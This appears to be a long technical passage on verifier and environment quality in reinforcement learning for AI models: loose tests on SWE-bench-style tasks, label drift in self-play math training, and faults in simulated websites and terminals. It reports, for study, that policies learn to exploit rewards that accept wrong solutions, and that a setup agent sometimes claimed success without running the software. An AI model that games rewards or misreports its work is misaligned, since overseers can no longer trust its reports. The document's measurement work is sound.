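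| Model searching for wrong patches | Tasks accepting a patch that behaves differently from the reference fix | Tasks where the difference appears on a case that the issue states |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without seeing the reference fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

Every row used the same tests, so the rate depends on the search as well as the tests. A low rate may only mean that the search was weak. The last row is closest to training, where the policy never sees the reference fix. Patches counted in the last column can more safely be called wrong, because a patch that differs from the reference fix on a case the issue doesn't mention may be a valid alternative.

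The sample was also small and not random. Rajan took the 49 tasks from the start of the dataset, and they covered only two of its 12 projects. Even with a random sample of that size, the 95% confidence interval around the first figure would be roughly 13% to 36%.

A deliberate search may find wrong patches that pass a test suite, but such patches may be rare in practice. Rajan therefore also checked passing attempts that developers had used to fine-tune a coding agent. Of 873 such attempts, 60.7% behaved differently from the reference fix on some input, and 19.4% did so on an input that the issue described. A model reviewed the 19.4% and judged that 6.9% of all the attempts were wrong fixes. Other model reviews put the share between 6.4% and 10.5%. In a sample from a newer public dataset, the share was 2.3%.

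Rajan's rates are far below the 26.1% in the SWE-Gym audit by Zhang and colleagues, who counted any confirmed damage to existing behavior, whether or not the issue mentioned it. Rajan counted only faults on cases described in the issue. The tasks and models also differ, so the gap doesn't show that one collection has better tests.

A team also cannot find loose tests by looking for tasks that many models pass. Across 134 public submissions to SWE-bench, the pass rate was 28.6 points higher on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could exploit than on other tasks of similar difficulty. But the gap was almost the same, at 27.1 points, when Rajan instead flagged every task on which Sonnet 5.5 could get any patch to pass, right or wrong. Most of the gap therefore reflected how easy the tasks were to pass.

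### Repairing tests that accept too much

Tests that a model writes to fill gaps in a suite often contain errors of their own. Rajan ran generated tests against the reference fix, and of the 105 that gave a clear pass or fail, 65 (61.9%) failed. Rajan examined six of these failures closely and found a specific bug in each test, such as a wrong import or an assertion that reversed the function's documented behavior. Adding these tests to a training suite would have replaced false positives with false negatives.

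Asking another model to approve the tests was a poor substitute for running them. A model judge classified certain tests as able to block the wrong patches they targeted, but 30 of the 61 judgments that execution could check were wrong. In the clearest comparison, the judge rated seven of eight exploitable tasks as repaired, while execution confirmed one.

Running each new test on the reference fix removes many errors, but it has the same weakness as the standard check, since it uses only one correct solution. For their hardened set, Zhang and colleagues also required each new test to accept every other passing patch that they hadn't identified as a false positive. That left 493 tests covering 143 of the 512 tasks. Most of the remaining tasks with known false positives had no other passing patch to check a new test against.

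### Do stronger tests train better models?

In the SWE-Gym experiment, hardening the tests made no detectable difference to the trained models' scores. Models trained on the hardened set scored 0.1 points lower on SWE-bench Verified and 1.1 points higher on SWE-bench Pro than those trained on the audited set. Both differences are well within the variation between seeds.

The new tests lowered training reward by about 13 points on the tasks they covered. To see whether the policy had changed, Zhang and colleagues took patches from the audited runs, which had trained without the new tests, and rescored them with those tests included. Reward fell by almost as much. In the two seeds they could compare, the policy trained with the new tests passed them only 0.4 and 1.8 points more often than the policy trained without them.

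The effect might be small because the new tests left the rewards in most groups unchanged. They covered 28% of the tasks and rejected about 19% of the passing patches on those tasks. When a right patch and a wrong patch in the same group both pass, they receive the same reward, so the update does not reinforce the right one over the wrong one unless a new test rejects the wrong one.

The benchmarks may also have missed an improvement, because they use the projects' ordinary tests, which accept some wrong patches too. A policy that learned to write fewer such patches could get the same score as before.

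Zhang's leaky-tests experiment avoided this problem by scoring the finished models with the larger suite, and it also found almost no loss from weaker tests. Before training on short Python problems from MBPP, Zhang set 1.5 points as the largest acceptable loss. The upper confidence limit on the observed loss was 0.75 points. False positives still did not become more common when Zhang extended training to 800 steps.

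This happened even though only wrong programs received credit in about 12% of the groups with at least one passing attempt. Zhang found that the untrained model already produced the same wrong outputs on most of the affected tasks, and argues that training selected among existing errors without teaching new ones.

The larger suite was also imperfect. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 rewarded attempts that it had rejected and confirmed that 48% were wrong programs. The other rejections included correct programs that failed faulty extra tests, as well as cases caused by invalid test inputs or time limits. An earlier version of the review had put the share of wrong programs at 69%. If the larger suite penalized some correct code, that may have offset part of its benefit.

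Liu and colleagues strengthened tests on a much larger scale and found that this improved training. They identified 5,351 tasks whose tests gave full reward to a plausible but wrong patch, and repaired the tests for 4,909 of them. They trained the same small model twice on the same 4,889 tasks, once with the original tests and once with the repaired ones. The model reached 59.1% on SWE-bench Verified by step 200 with the repaired tests, but never exceeded 55.5% through step 350 with the original ones.

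The run with better tests looked worse during training. By step 250, all eight attempts in a group passed on 29.0% of its tasks, compared with 40.9% for the run with weak tests. Because both runs used the same tasks, Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to incorrect solutions that passed the weak tests.

The three experiments can be consistent. Every task in the *Arctic-SWE* comparison had tests known to be too loose, while the new tests in the SWE-Gym experiment covered about a quarter of the tasks, and 77 of the 250 MBPP training tasks showed a leak before training. The MBPP experiment also used a much smaller model and far shorter problems. But most of the *Arctic-SWE* comparisons used one seed, and scores for the same training set varied by one to two points between seeds in the SWE-Gym study, which makes a gap of 3.6 points less convincing. The lead at successive checkpoints adds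 less evidence than it seems to, because all the checkpoints come from the same two runs.

The case for removing tasks that reject correct fixes is therefore currently stronger than the case that catching more false positives improves a model. But research on how verifier errors affect learning suggests that false positives can do more damage under other conditions, particularly when they follow a pattern the policy can learn.

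### What human screening misses

If automated checks are weak, people can read the tasks instead. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had annotators remove tasks with vague issues or unfair tests. But OpenAI withdrew its support for the benchmark in February 2026 (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*). According to Rajan's summary, OpenAI's audit found that at least 59.4% of 138 hard tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions.

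OpenAI audited tasks that models often failed, so that percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. Even if every other task were sound, about 82 of the 500 tasks (16%) would have tests that reject correct solutions. The high rate among hard tasks fits the pattern in SWE-Gym.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. Its tasks include human-written requirements and interface descriptions, which should reduce unstated demands. Five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of those tasks were also broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* attributes the faults to the tasks' origin in real software projects, which left some tasks too strict, too vague or misleading.

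Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), a team from Scale AI and Reflection AI, then repaired the benchmark. They report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that they changed 391 of its 731 tasks and discarded another 89. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the review. The total of 480 tasks is higher than OpenAI's estimate partly because it includes 247 with faults in the grading setup or the software environment. Without those and 21 miscellaneous cases, 212 tasks remain, or 29% of the benchmark, although the two audits may not have picked the same ones.

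The most common fault in the tasks' content, found in 141 tasks, was tests that required something the instructions never stated. To check a repair, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix wrote a solution from the revised instructions alone. The team kept the repair only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This check resembles the use of alternative fixes in the SWE-Gym audit, but it is stronger because the engineer worked without the reference fix, which the SWE-Gym agents had available.

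A single independent solution can show that tests are too strict, but it gives little evidence of whether they are too loose. The engineers discarded 33 tasks whose tests checked too little, and mostly did not write new tests. Rajan then searched a sample of 100 tasks from the repaired benchmark and found that 23 still accepted a wrong patch. In another 35, a patch passed but it was unclear whether it was correct. Models judged the patches without human review, but for each of the 23 tasks Rajan also produced a test that the reference fix passed and the wrong patch failed.

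### Model judges and disputed specifications

All the large audits use models to flag suspicious tests, because paying engineers to read thousands of tasks is expensive. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, measured how well a model finds faults when they aren't confirmed by running code. They compared its findings with 21 faults that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, had fixed independently. The model found 14 of the 21. It reported 24 faults in those tasks, and 58% of them matched one of the maintainers' fixes, though some of the others may have been real faults that the maintainers had missed.

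The SWE-Gym audit supports its verdicts by running patches. This can prove that the tests reject an alternative fix, but whether they should accept it is still a matter of judgment. Two of the study's authors labeled a sample of assertions without knowing the audit's verdicts. Both agreed that the issue left the tested behavior open for 33 of the 45 assertions that the audit had flagged, including all eight from never-solved tasks but only 25 of 37 from tasks that the model sometimes solved. Applying the latter proportion to the 20% of sometimes-solved tasks with flawed tests would reduce that share to about 13%, which is also the share that both models upheld.

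The models agreed less about false positives. Claude labeled 38% of the passing patches incorrect and GPT labeled 59%. When the same two authors reviewed 15 confirmed false positives, one considered 10 incorrect and the other 12. The 26.1% rate therefore has errors in both directions, because the rule misses incomplete fixes and counts some patches that a person would accept.

A single reading by a model may be nearly enough to find tests that are too strict. Claude's initial rating agreed with the audit's final verdict on 91% of tasks, and GPT's on 95%. These figures somewhat overstate the models' accuracy, because the audit accepted their ratings whenever neither model raised a doubt. However, a follow-up on 79 cleared tasks found only two errors, which suggests that the models rarely missed a fault. Model use for the whole audit cost at least $1.30 per task, not counting some of the GPT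 runs, while a new task typically costs $200 or more.

Some disagreements come from the specification and would remain even with a perfect judge. Developers joining a project are expected to infer many unstated requirements, so one could defend a strict test for rewarding familiarity with the project's habits. Zhang and colleagues accept part of this argument. They count an assertion as faulty if the policy could only have guessed the answer, such as when a test requires the exact wording of a message that appears nowhere in the issue or the code, but not if the repository makes the answer clear, for example through a consistent naming convention.

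Dan and colleagues similarly required their instructions to state any new behavior that a hidden test checked, but not how the reference fix implemented it. Even with that rule, the engineers rejected the audit's complaints about 45 tasks, and 26 of those complaints were that the instructions gave away too much of the solution. Adding detail to the instructions makes a test fairer but the task easier, and reviewers can disagree about how much to include.

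The reference fix can't always settle such disputes. In 15 of the training attempts that Rajan examined, the patch followed the issue more closely than the reference fix did.

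## Are the tasks a model writes for itself well-posed and correctly answered?

Every repair task taken from GitHub comes with a developer's fix, so reviewers know that at least one solution exists. When a model writes its own training tasks, nobody supplies a reference solution, and the training program has to determine whether each task makes sense and what its correct answer is. Systems differ mainly in whether they base this on the solver's own answers, the result of running code, or a document.

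### Using the majority answer as the label

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) started with two copies of the same language model, one to propose math problems and one to solve them, and trained them in alternating rounds. It relied entirely on the solver's answers.

In each round the proposer trains first, for five steps. Its prompt asks for a new competition-style problem. The solver, whose weights stay fixed during this phase, answers each problem ten times. The most common answer becomes the label, and the share of answers that match it, s, determines the proposer's reward:

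reward ∝ min(s, 1 − s)

The reward is zero when all ten answers agree and highest when half of them match the label. Huang and colleagues scale it to run from 0 to 1, so it equals 2 min(s, 1 − s), where s is the fraction of answers that match the label. They then subtract a penalty for problems whose wording resembles that of others in the batch.

Next, the proposer writes 8,000 problems and the solver answers each one ten times. The program keeps the problems on which three to seven answers match the majority. The solver trains on these for 15 steps, with five attempts per problem, and gets a reward of 1 when its answer matches the label and 0 otherwise. The next round uses the updated solver. After three rounds, the average score of Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base across seven math benchmarks had risen by about 6.5 points.

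Nothing outside the two models checks the problems or the labels. Suppose the proposer generates the question "How many posts does a 60-meter fence have if there is a post every 5 meters?" A straight fence with a post at each end has 13, while a closed loop has 12, and the problem doesn't mention the shape. If the solver outputs 13 five times and 12 five times, then s = 0.5 and the proposer gets the maximum reward. The problem also passes the filter, and the program has to choose one of the tied answers as the label, say 13. If each training attempt is equally likely to give either answer, about 94% of groups of five will contain both attempts that match the label and attempts that don't, producing a gradient that trains the solver to answer as if the fence were straight.

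Several other kinds of problem would look much the same to the training program:

| Problem | The solver's ten answers | Label | Proposer's reward before any penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, errors scattered | 5 correct, 5 different errors | Correct | 1.0 |
| Hard, with a tempting mistake | 4 correct, 6 with the same error | Wrong | 0.8 |
| Ambiguous | 5 for each reading | One of two defensible answers | 1.0 |
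| Missing information | 4 with the same guess, 6 different guesses | A guess | 0.8 |

All four problems pass the filter. The reward depends only on how many answers match one another, so it cannot distinguish a hard problem from a defective one. Sampling a hundred answers instead of ten would measure s more precisely, but it would not show why the solver's answers differ. The value of s also cannot be zero, because the most common answer always matches itself, so a problem with no solution looks like one that the solver sometimes gets right.

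The tempting mistake does the most direct harm because its label is wrong, so the verifier rejects every correct attempt. FN is then 1, and the earlier formula for the chance of acceptance reduces to FP × (1 − p), so the reward falls as the solver gets the problem right more often.

Huang and colleagues argue that the filter also provides some quality control, because very low agreement often indicates an ambiguous or ill-posed problem. This is plausible when the answers are widely scattered, but the filter is likely to keep an ambiguous problem with two popular answers. Training without the filter lowered the average score by 1.7 points in mathematics and 4.5 points in general reasoning. But the filter also removes problems that are too easy or too hard, so this comparison can't show how much of the drop came from defective problems.

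### Label accuracy over successive rounds

To check the labels, Huang and colleagues sampled 200 of the filtered problems from each of the first three rounds and compared the labels with answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they assumed made no mistakes. They also reported accuracies through a fourth round, using Google's Gemini as the reference.

| Round | Labels matching GPT-4o | Labels matching Gemini | Solver's average on math benchmarks |
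|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.0% | 71.0% | 48.1 |
| 2 | 69.0% | 56.2% | 48.4 |
| 3 | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.1 |
| 4 | – | 42.2% | 46.5 |

The decline is too large to be sampling error. The absolute accuracy is much less certain. The two measurements differ by 14 points in the third round, although they may not have used the same problems, and a mismatch can mean that the label is wrong, the reference model is wrong, or the problem has no single answer. For the fence problem, GPT-4o would have to choose 12 or 13, and its choice would determine whether the label counted as right.

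Huang and colleagues attribute the decline to harder problems, which the majority answer gets right less often. As evidence, they report that the solver saved after the first round matched GPT-4o's answers on 59% of first-round problems but only 47% of third-round problems. But that solver had trained on first-round problems, which may have given it an advantage on them. The untrained model's score rose from 48.0% on first-round problems to 52.5% on second-round problems, then fell to 44.0% on third-round problems. A larger share of defective problems would also lower these scores.

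The benchmark average kept rising until fewer than half of the labels matched Gemini's answers, so benchmark scores alone would not have revealed that the labels were getting worse. It is unclear whether wrong labels caused the average to drop in the fourth round. Huang and colleagues doubt that they were the main cause, because a 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked in the first round, when 70.6% of its labels were right, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving when only 48.8% of its labels were right. They suspect that training only on self-generated data reduces variety or amplifies the model's biases.

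That comparison doesn't rule out label errors, because a smaller model may tolerate fewer of them. The accuracies were also closer in the rounds after each model's peak, at 53.4% for the small model and 42.2% for the larger one. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) favor accumulated label errors as the explanation for a similar slowdown in another self-training system, but they infer this from flattening benchmark scores. They also criticize self-play research for relying on such scores and reporting little about the generated data.

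Huang and colleagues got less accurate labels when they used one model both to write the problems and to answer them. Label accuracy fell from 63.4% in the first round to 32.6% in the third, and the benchmark average declined from the second round onward. They suggest that a model is overconfident about problems it wrote itself.

### Getting the answer by running code

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, also used one model for both roles but took the answers from a Python interpreter. The model writes a short program and an input, and the interpreter runs the program to find the output. Depending on the task, the solver has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program from a short description and examples of inputs and outputs.

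A proposed program has to run without an error, return something, use no restricted packages, and give the same output in two separate runs. For output prediction, these checks come close to guaranteeing that the task is well-posed and the label correct, because the label is the output the interpreter produced by running the program. The main gap is that two runs may agree by chance, so a program that returns one of two values with equal probability will pass half the time.

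Tasks that ask for an input can have many correct answers, so the verifier runs the program on the solver's input and accepts any input that gives the required output. Tasks that ask for a program are more easily ill-posed. Infinitely many programs fit a handful of examples, and the description is supposed to narrow the choice, but Zhao and colleagues put no constraints on what the description says. The proposer could write "sort the list" for a program that reverses it. A solver that followed this description would fail the hidden examples, unless the visible ones revealed the mistake.

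Executing a task's program also doesn't show that the task is worth learning from. For example, the only program that Zhao and colleagues supplied to start the process is valid, but it just returns its input.

A falling solve rate is easier to interpret when the labels come from running code than it is in R-Zero. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) collected 800 output-prediction tasks from different stages of an Absolute Zero run and had two fixed models attempt them. The solve rate was lower on tasks from later in the run. The interpreter supplied the answers, so wrong labels are unlikely to explain the drop, and the tasks had probably become harder.

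### Getting the answer from a document

Most subjects have no equivalent of a Python interpreter for checking answers, so *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses web documents instead. The proposer writes a question from a passage and extracts the answer, and the solver has to answer without seeing the passage. The passage may contain information the solver lacks, so the reference answer doesn't have to come from the model's existing knowledge.

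SPICE checks each question much less strictly than Absolute Zero does. It counts a question as valid if it has the right format and the program can parse it. This guarantees that the verifier can compare answers with the label, but the passage may not support the label, the passage may be false, or the question may not make sense on its own. For example, "How many samples did the researchers collect?" may have an exact answer in the passage, but a solver without the passage can't tell which researchers the question refers to.

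The proposer's reward doesn't reliably discourage such questions. It is highest when half the solver's eight attempts match the label, but it falls slowly on either side. On a multiple-choice question with four options, two of eight blind guesses will match the label on average. SPICE's formula would then give the proposer a reward of 0.82 out of a possible 1.

In one published example, the label came from the source passage but did not follow exactly from the question. The passage gives the sizes of the Sun and Moon and the distance from Earth to the Sun. The proposer invented a planet whose moon exactly covers its star and asked for the distance to the star. The label was 149.6 million kilometers, the Earth–Sun distance in the passage, but the numbers in the question give about 149.7 million. This was harmless because the other three answer choices were far from the correct value. If the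 question had required an exact number, the verifier would have rejected a correct calculation.

Documents improved the trained model's average benchmark score, which was 43.9% with them and 40.7% without. But this comparison doesn't show whether the documents made the labels more accurate or just gave the proposer more varied material.

*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes *R-Few*, a system that gives the proposer a few human-written examples and mixes human problems into the curriculum. The examples can steer the proposer toward sensible problems, but they don't verify the answers to new ones.

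### Does it matter more to filter the tasks or ground the reward?

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, tested the two safeguards separately on Python output-prediction tasks. Their filter admitted a program only if it ran and gave the same output twice. With the filter off, every proposal that the training program could parse entered the pool. The solver received either a grounded reward, which was 1 for matching the executed output, or an agreement reward, which was the share of 16 attempts that gave the same answer. The proposer earned more when the solver failed, as judged against either the executed output or the output the proposer had claimed.

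A repeat of the experiment used an artificial language with 15 operators, where every expression that runs produces a single integer. The table gives accuracy on held-out tasks. The untrained model scored about 14% in Python and 53% in the artificial language.

| Solver's reward | Proposer's reference | Python, filter on | Python, filter off | Artificial language, filter on | Artificial language, filter off |
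|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Executed output | 71% | 0.2% | 61% | 50% |
| Grounded | Claimed output | not run | 0.6% | not run | 58% |
| Agreement | Executed output | 67% | 0.2% | 63% | 38% |
| Agreement | Claimed output | 67% | 0.7% | 60% | 18% |

The filter mattered far more in Python. Every model trained with it improved, even when the solver's reward didn't depend on a correct answer, and every model trained without it collapsed. Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict filter is enough to keep training stable, and that none of the rewards they tested can do so without one.

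The second part of this conclusion doesn't hold in the artificial language. Without the filter, solvers with a grounded reward stayed near the untrained score, while those rewarded for agreement fell well below it. Grounding the reward therefore matters when the tasks already have a single answer. With 150 test questions, the margin of error is about 8 points, so differences among scores from 50% to 63% mean little.

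The two safeguards also overlap. A grounded reward needs a fixed correct answer, which a program with a changing output does not have. The filter works by running the program, so it is a form of grounding too. The experiment is good evidence for checking tasks by execution before training on them, but it doesn't show that R-Zero's filter, which uses only how often the solver's answers agree with each other, would give the same protection.

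Agreement rewards failed as they did in the run that Gupta and Joshi describe. In Python without the filter, nearly all the attempts at a task agreed on a wrong answer after about 200 steps, which left no gradient to correct them.

Pu and colleagues also tested partial filters, using agreement rewards and the proposer's claimed outputs. When the filter let through 5% of the programs that had failed its check, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy on training tasks grew from 0.16 to 0.44, but held-out accuracy only fell from 67.4% to 66.8%. Held-out accuracy was still 65.1% at 20% leakage, then fell to 0.4% at 40%. Even at 40%, a broader average that included other kinds of task was slightly above its starting value. Comparing rewards with correct answers on the training tasks would have given the earliest warning.

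When Pu and colleagues trained with a strict filter for 150 steps and then allowed 5% leakage, accuracy at step 500 was 48.1%, compared with 68.6% when the filter stayed strict throughout. This drop is hard to reconcile with their other results, since the same leakage from the first step did almost no damage. They used one 4-billion-parameter model and report one result per setting, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

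### What to measure and report

Tasks can fail in different ways that need different repairs, so reporting four measures separately is more useful than reporting a single "valid task" rate.

Well-posedness is the share of proposed tasks whose wording makes clear what counts as a correct answer. A reviewer can measure it by reading each task without seeing the label and listing every reasonable interpretation. The fence problem fails because two interpretations give different answers. An even split in the solver's answers is a good reason to send a task for review, but not to reject it.

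Solvability is the share of well-posed tasks that someone can complete with the information and tools the solver will have. One verified solution shows that a task is solvable, but failed attempts are much weaker evidence that it is not, as the SWE-Gym audit showed. In SPICE, the person or model checking solvability should not see the document, because the solver does not see it.

Answer accuracy is the share of well-posed, solvable tasks whose label matches an independent check. The reference judge has to stay the same in every round, because a change of judge can look like a change in the data, and people need to review some of its answers. A team can also test its labeling method on problems with known answers, as *SeRL* (2025) does by comparing majority-vote rewards with rewards from a rule-based checker. Accuracy on those problems may not carry over to problems the model writes.

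The rejection rate by cause is the share of all proposals that fail each check, such as format, execution, repeatability, duplication or difficulty. If the program stops at the first failure, it undercounts failures of the later checks, so a team should run every check on a sample of proposals.

The first three measures need samples from both before and after filtering, because filtering can hide a decline in the quality of the tasks the proposer writes. Suppose a filter accepts every sound task and 2% of defective ones. Early in training, 800 of 1,000 proposals are sound, so the filter keeps 804 tasks, of which 99.5% are sound. Later, only 200 of 1,000 are sound, and it keeps 216 tasks, of which 93% are sound. The share of sound proposals has fallen from 80% to 20%, but someone who inspects only the retained tasks sees a drop of about 7 points. If the program then adds 588 of the earlier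 retained tasks to bring the batch back to 804, 98% of the batch is sound.

Absolute Zero fills incomplete batches with previously validated tasks. SPICE allows up to 1,024 attempts per document and trains the solver on one valid question, so the solver's data look the same whether most of the proposer's attempts succeeded or only a few did. R-Zero's published label accuracies describe filtered problems, so the proposer's unfiltered output may have been worse.

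A model can keep improving on stored tasks after new ones run short, so its progress can hide the shortage. In an experiment by Pu and colleagues with a strict filter and grounded rewards, the model learned quickly for about 160 steps while the proposer supplied new tasks. It then improved more slowly by reusing old tasks until about step 440, when it stopped improving.

A high rejection rate can result from the difficulty requirement rather than from defective tasks. Late in the strict-filter run with agreement rewards, fewer than 1% of proposals were eligible for training. Pu and colleagues attribute this to the required level of difficulty, because letting through up to 20% of the programs that failed the validity check did not increase the eligible share. Loosening that check would have added faulty tasks without solving the shortage, and they recommend changing the curriculum or adding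 tasks from outside.

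## Does a simulated environment behave like the real one?

A policy that predicts the output of short programs needs no simulation, because a Python interpreter gives the same output during training as anywhere else. Many other tasks involve systems that belong to someone else, such as shops, customer databases and email accounts. A policy can't practice thousands of purchases on a live shop, so it trains in a substitute, which may be a private copy of real software, a model-generated website, or a language model that writes the response to each action. Yang and colleagues argue that generated environments help only if they preserve the dynamics and consequences of the system they replace.

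### Three kinds of fault

An environment may fail to run reliably, run but respond wrongly, or respond correctly but have tasks that don't represent the intended use.

Unreliable software crashes, stalls under load, or carries state over from an earlier episode (one run of the environment from reset to finish). Suppose the task is to add a meeting to a calendar, and the meeting from the previous episode is still there. A verifier that checks whether the meeting exists will reward the policy even if it does nothing. Auriel W describes leftover state, among other faults, in *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, a guide based on years of reading rollouts, including work on Google's Gemini models.

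Wrong responses are harder to notice because nothing crashes. In another of Auriel W's examples, a sales agent uses a mock customer database that returns records several minutes out of date when it is busy. The agent acts sensibly on the old records, loses reward for it, and learns to avoid the correct workflow.

The software can also work correctly while the training data doesn't match what the model will see in real use. If every customer record in training is complete and well formatted, the policy never learns to handle the typos and missing fields in real records. The LegoEnv environments had a gap of this kind because every request required the model to change something.

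In *Gym-Anything*, Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck (2026) tried to make training tasks more representative by choosing software according to its economic importance. They listed about 16,600 applications and estimated how much of US GDP depends on each. A language model with web search supplied some of these estimates. They could run about 3,400 of the applications for free on their own machines, and they built environments for 200 of these. Where an important program didn't qualify, they substituted the closest one that did, so an agent may train on a faithful copy of a program that its users don't have.

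### What to measure

No single number covers all three kinds of fault. The following measures each catch some of them.

| Measure | Definition | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Executability | Share of episodes that start, accept actions and finish without a software failure | Wrong responses that produce no error |
| Reset reproducibility | Share of repeat runs in which the same actions from the same starting state give the same responses | A wrong response that occurs every time |
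| Transition accuracy | Share of actions after which the response and the hidden state match those of the real system | Actions that the testers didn't try, and how serious each error is |
| Task feasibility | Share of tasks that some sequence of allowed actions can complete | Routes that work only in the simulation, and correct routes that it blocks |
| Solve rate under a fixed agent | Share of attempts that succeed when the agent never changes | Whether a drop comes from harder tasks or a broken environment |
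| Transfer to an external environment | Change in the agent's score elsewhere after training in this environment | Which fault limited the gain, and faults that the external tasks don't touch |

Tests of reset reproducibility should allow some differences, because timestamps and process numbers vary between runs of a real computer. Some real systems also respond at random. For those, a fair test compares the spread of responses in the simulation with the spread in the real system.

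Environment failures can harm training even when they are rare. As a rule of thumb, Auriel W suggests that if the environment causes more than 5% of episodes to fail, the team should fix it before doing anything else. Suppose exactly 5% fail, each failure scores zero, and the policy always solves the task when the software works. In groups of 16 attempts, 56% of groups will contain at least one failure. Without the failures, every attempt would succeed and these groups would contribute no gradient. If only one attempt in a group fails, it gets an advantage of −3.87, which lowers the probability of its actions even though they were correct. Auriel W recommends stopping a faulty episode immediately and excluding it from the update.

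A coding agent's report that software works is poor evidence that it runs. Aggarwal and colleagues had an agent install and configure each program, and it sometimes left the program at a setup wizard, filled it with placeholder data, or claimed success without running it. They added a second agent to check screenshots and logs against a list of requirements. A screenshot can show that the program reached the right starting screen, but not how the program responds to the policy's clicks.

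### How small errors accumulate

An environment can have high transition accuracy and still get many episodes wrong. If each step is right with probability *a*, and errors are independent, then

chance that an episode of *n* steps is wholly right = *a*ⁿ

With *a* = 0.98 and *n* = 30, the result is about 0.55, so about 45% of episodes contain at least one wrong response. For 90% of 30-step episodes to have no errors, each step would have to be right about 99.65% of the time. Some of the tasks that Aggarwal and colleagues built take over 500 steps. At 98% accuracy per step, only about one 500-step episode in 24,000 would have no errors.

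Errors are rarely independent, because one mistake about the state of the world can cause several more. A step accuracy of 98% means an average of 0.6 errors per 30-step episode. If those errors fall in clusters of six, only 10% of episodes contain any, but those episodes are much worse. Step accuracy is the same whether or not errors cluster, so a team should also report the share of episodes with no errors.

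The usual way of measuring step accuracy can miss this problem. A tester gives the simulator a recording from the real system up to some point and asks for the next response. Every prediction then starts from a correct history, whereas in training the simulator has to continue from its own earlier output. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of deleting a file. The command normally prints nothing, so a simulator that prints nothing gets that step right. Whether it has kept track of the deletion becomes clear only several steps later, when the agent tries to read the file and should get an error message.

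### Errors that training amplifies

A made-up process number in a simulated terminal will hardly ever affect what the policy learns, but a simulated shop that records an order when the agent submits an empty form can ruin the training run.

Suppose the policy correctly completes 5% of its orders and is rewarded for submitting an empty form in another 1% of attempts. If each attempt takes 30 steps and this is the only fault, the shop responds correctly at 99.97% of steps. But one in six rewarded attempts used the fault, and submitting an empty form is easier to repeat than completing an order. If the policy eventually submits empty forms in 60% of attempts, the shop still responds correctly at 98% of steps, even though most attempts would fail in a real shop.

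Transition accuracy therefore depends on which policy is acting. A team that measured it before training would have to measure it again on the policy's later attempts, and should deliberately look for errors that increase the policy's reward, since the policy tends to trigger these more often as it learns. Errors that wrongly punish an action appear less often in the logs as the policy stops taking that action, even though they are still in the environment.

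Roboticists encountered the same problem in simulators of physical space. Kadian and colleagues (*Sim2Real Predictivity*, 2020) ran navigation models both in a simulator and on a real robot in a matching room, then correlated the two sets of results. The correlation was weak with the simulator's original settings. The models had learned to slide along walls after hitting them, which the simulator allowed but the real robot could not do. Changing the simulator's settings made the correlation much stronger.

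A strong correlation means that the simulator ranks agents correctly, but it can still mispredict how often they succeed. If three agents succeed 50%, 60% and 70% of the time in simulation but 20%, 30% and 40% in reality, the correlation is perfect and every prediction is 30 percentage points too high. Such a simulator is good enough for choosing between agents but not for deciding whether to deploy one.

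To measure how much performance an agent loses by training in simulation, researchers need a comparison agent trained in the real system. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) includes one for systems of connected devices. It reports a severe gap, because the simulation-trained agent transferred poorly when real-world factors were involved.

### Checking and repairing generated websites

When a language model generates a website, each page can look normal even though the site as a whole doesn't work. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 500 sites this way for shopping, banking, healthcare and three other fields. Each site had 15 to 30 pages, a database, and tasks with a program to check whether they were completed. A search found a working sequence of actions for only 48.6% of the tasks.

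One task was to buy a wireless mouse for under $30. The mouse cost $24.99 on the product list and $34.99 on its own page. The "Add to cart" button changed what the page displayed but didn't add anything to the cart in the database, and the route to the cart page was broken. The task counted as complete when the order's status became "placed", but no button on the site could set that status, so the policy would have failed whatever it did.

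Zhang and colleagues checked the sites in two stages. Ordinary code checked for broken links, unreachable pages and invalid database entries. Then four copies of GPT-4, each with different instructions, checked for faults in page structure, content, consistency between pages, and task feasibility. A fault in one category often causes another, so after each report, the copies responsible for related faults rechecked the affected pages. The repair program fixed the most serious faults first, unless they depended on other faults, and edited only the parts identified in the report. The share of feasible tasks was 90.7% after three rounds and 94.8% at the end.

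They also limited what a language model could invent while the site was running. Code handles scrolling, typing and moving between pages. When an action should change the database, such as placing an order, a model proposes the change and code rejects it if it breaks the site's rules. The site's state was 96.3% faithful to a reference run. Having a model simulate every step raised fidelity to 97.1% but used nearly six times as many tokens. Without the rule check, fidelity fell to 88.2%.

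The 94.8% figure needs an independent check because the repair program used the same kind of search that produced it, so repaired tasks could have passed the search while still being impossible. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a second, separately written search program that tried actions in a different order on a sample of 120 environments and 720 tasks. They also replayed 240 of the tasks by hand.

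| Result | Raw sites | Checked and repaired sites |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible according to the original search | 48.6% | 94.8% |
| Feasible according to the second search | 46.1% | 92.9% |
| Feasible according to the authors' replay | 44.8% | 91.7% |
| Falsely feasible | 12.4% | 2.3% |

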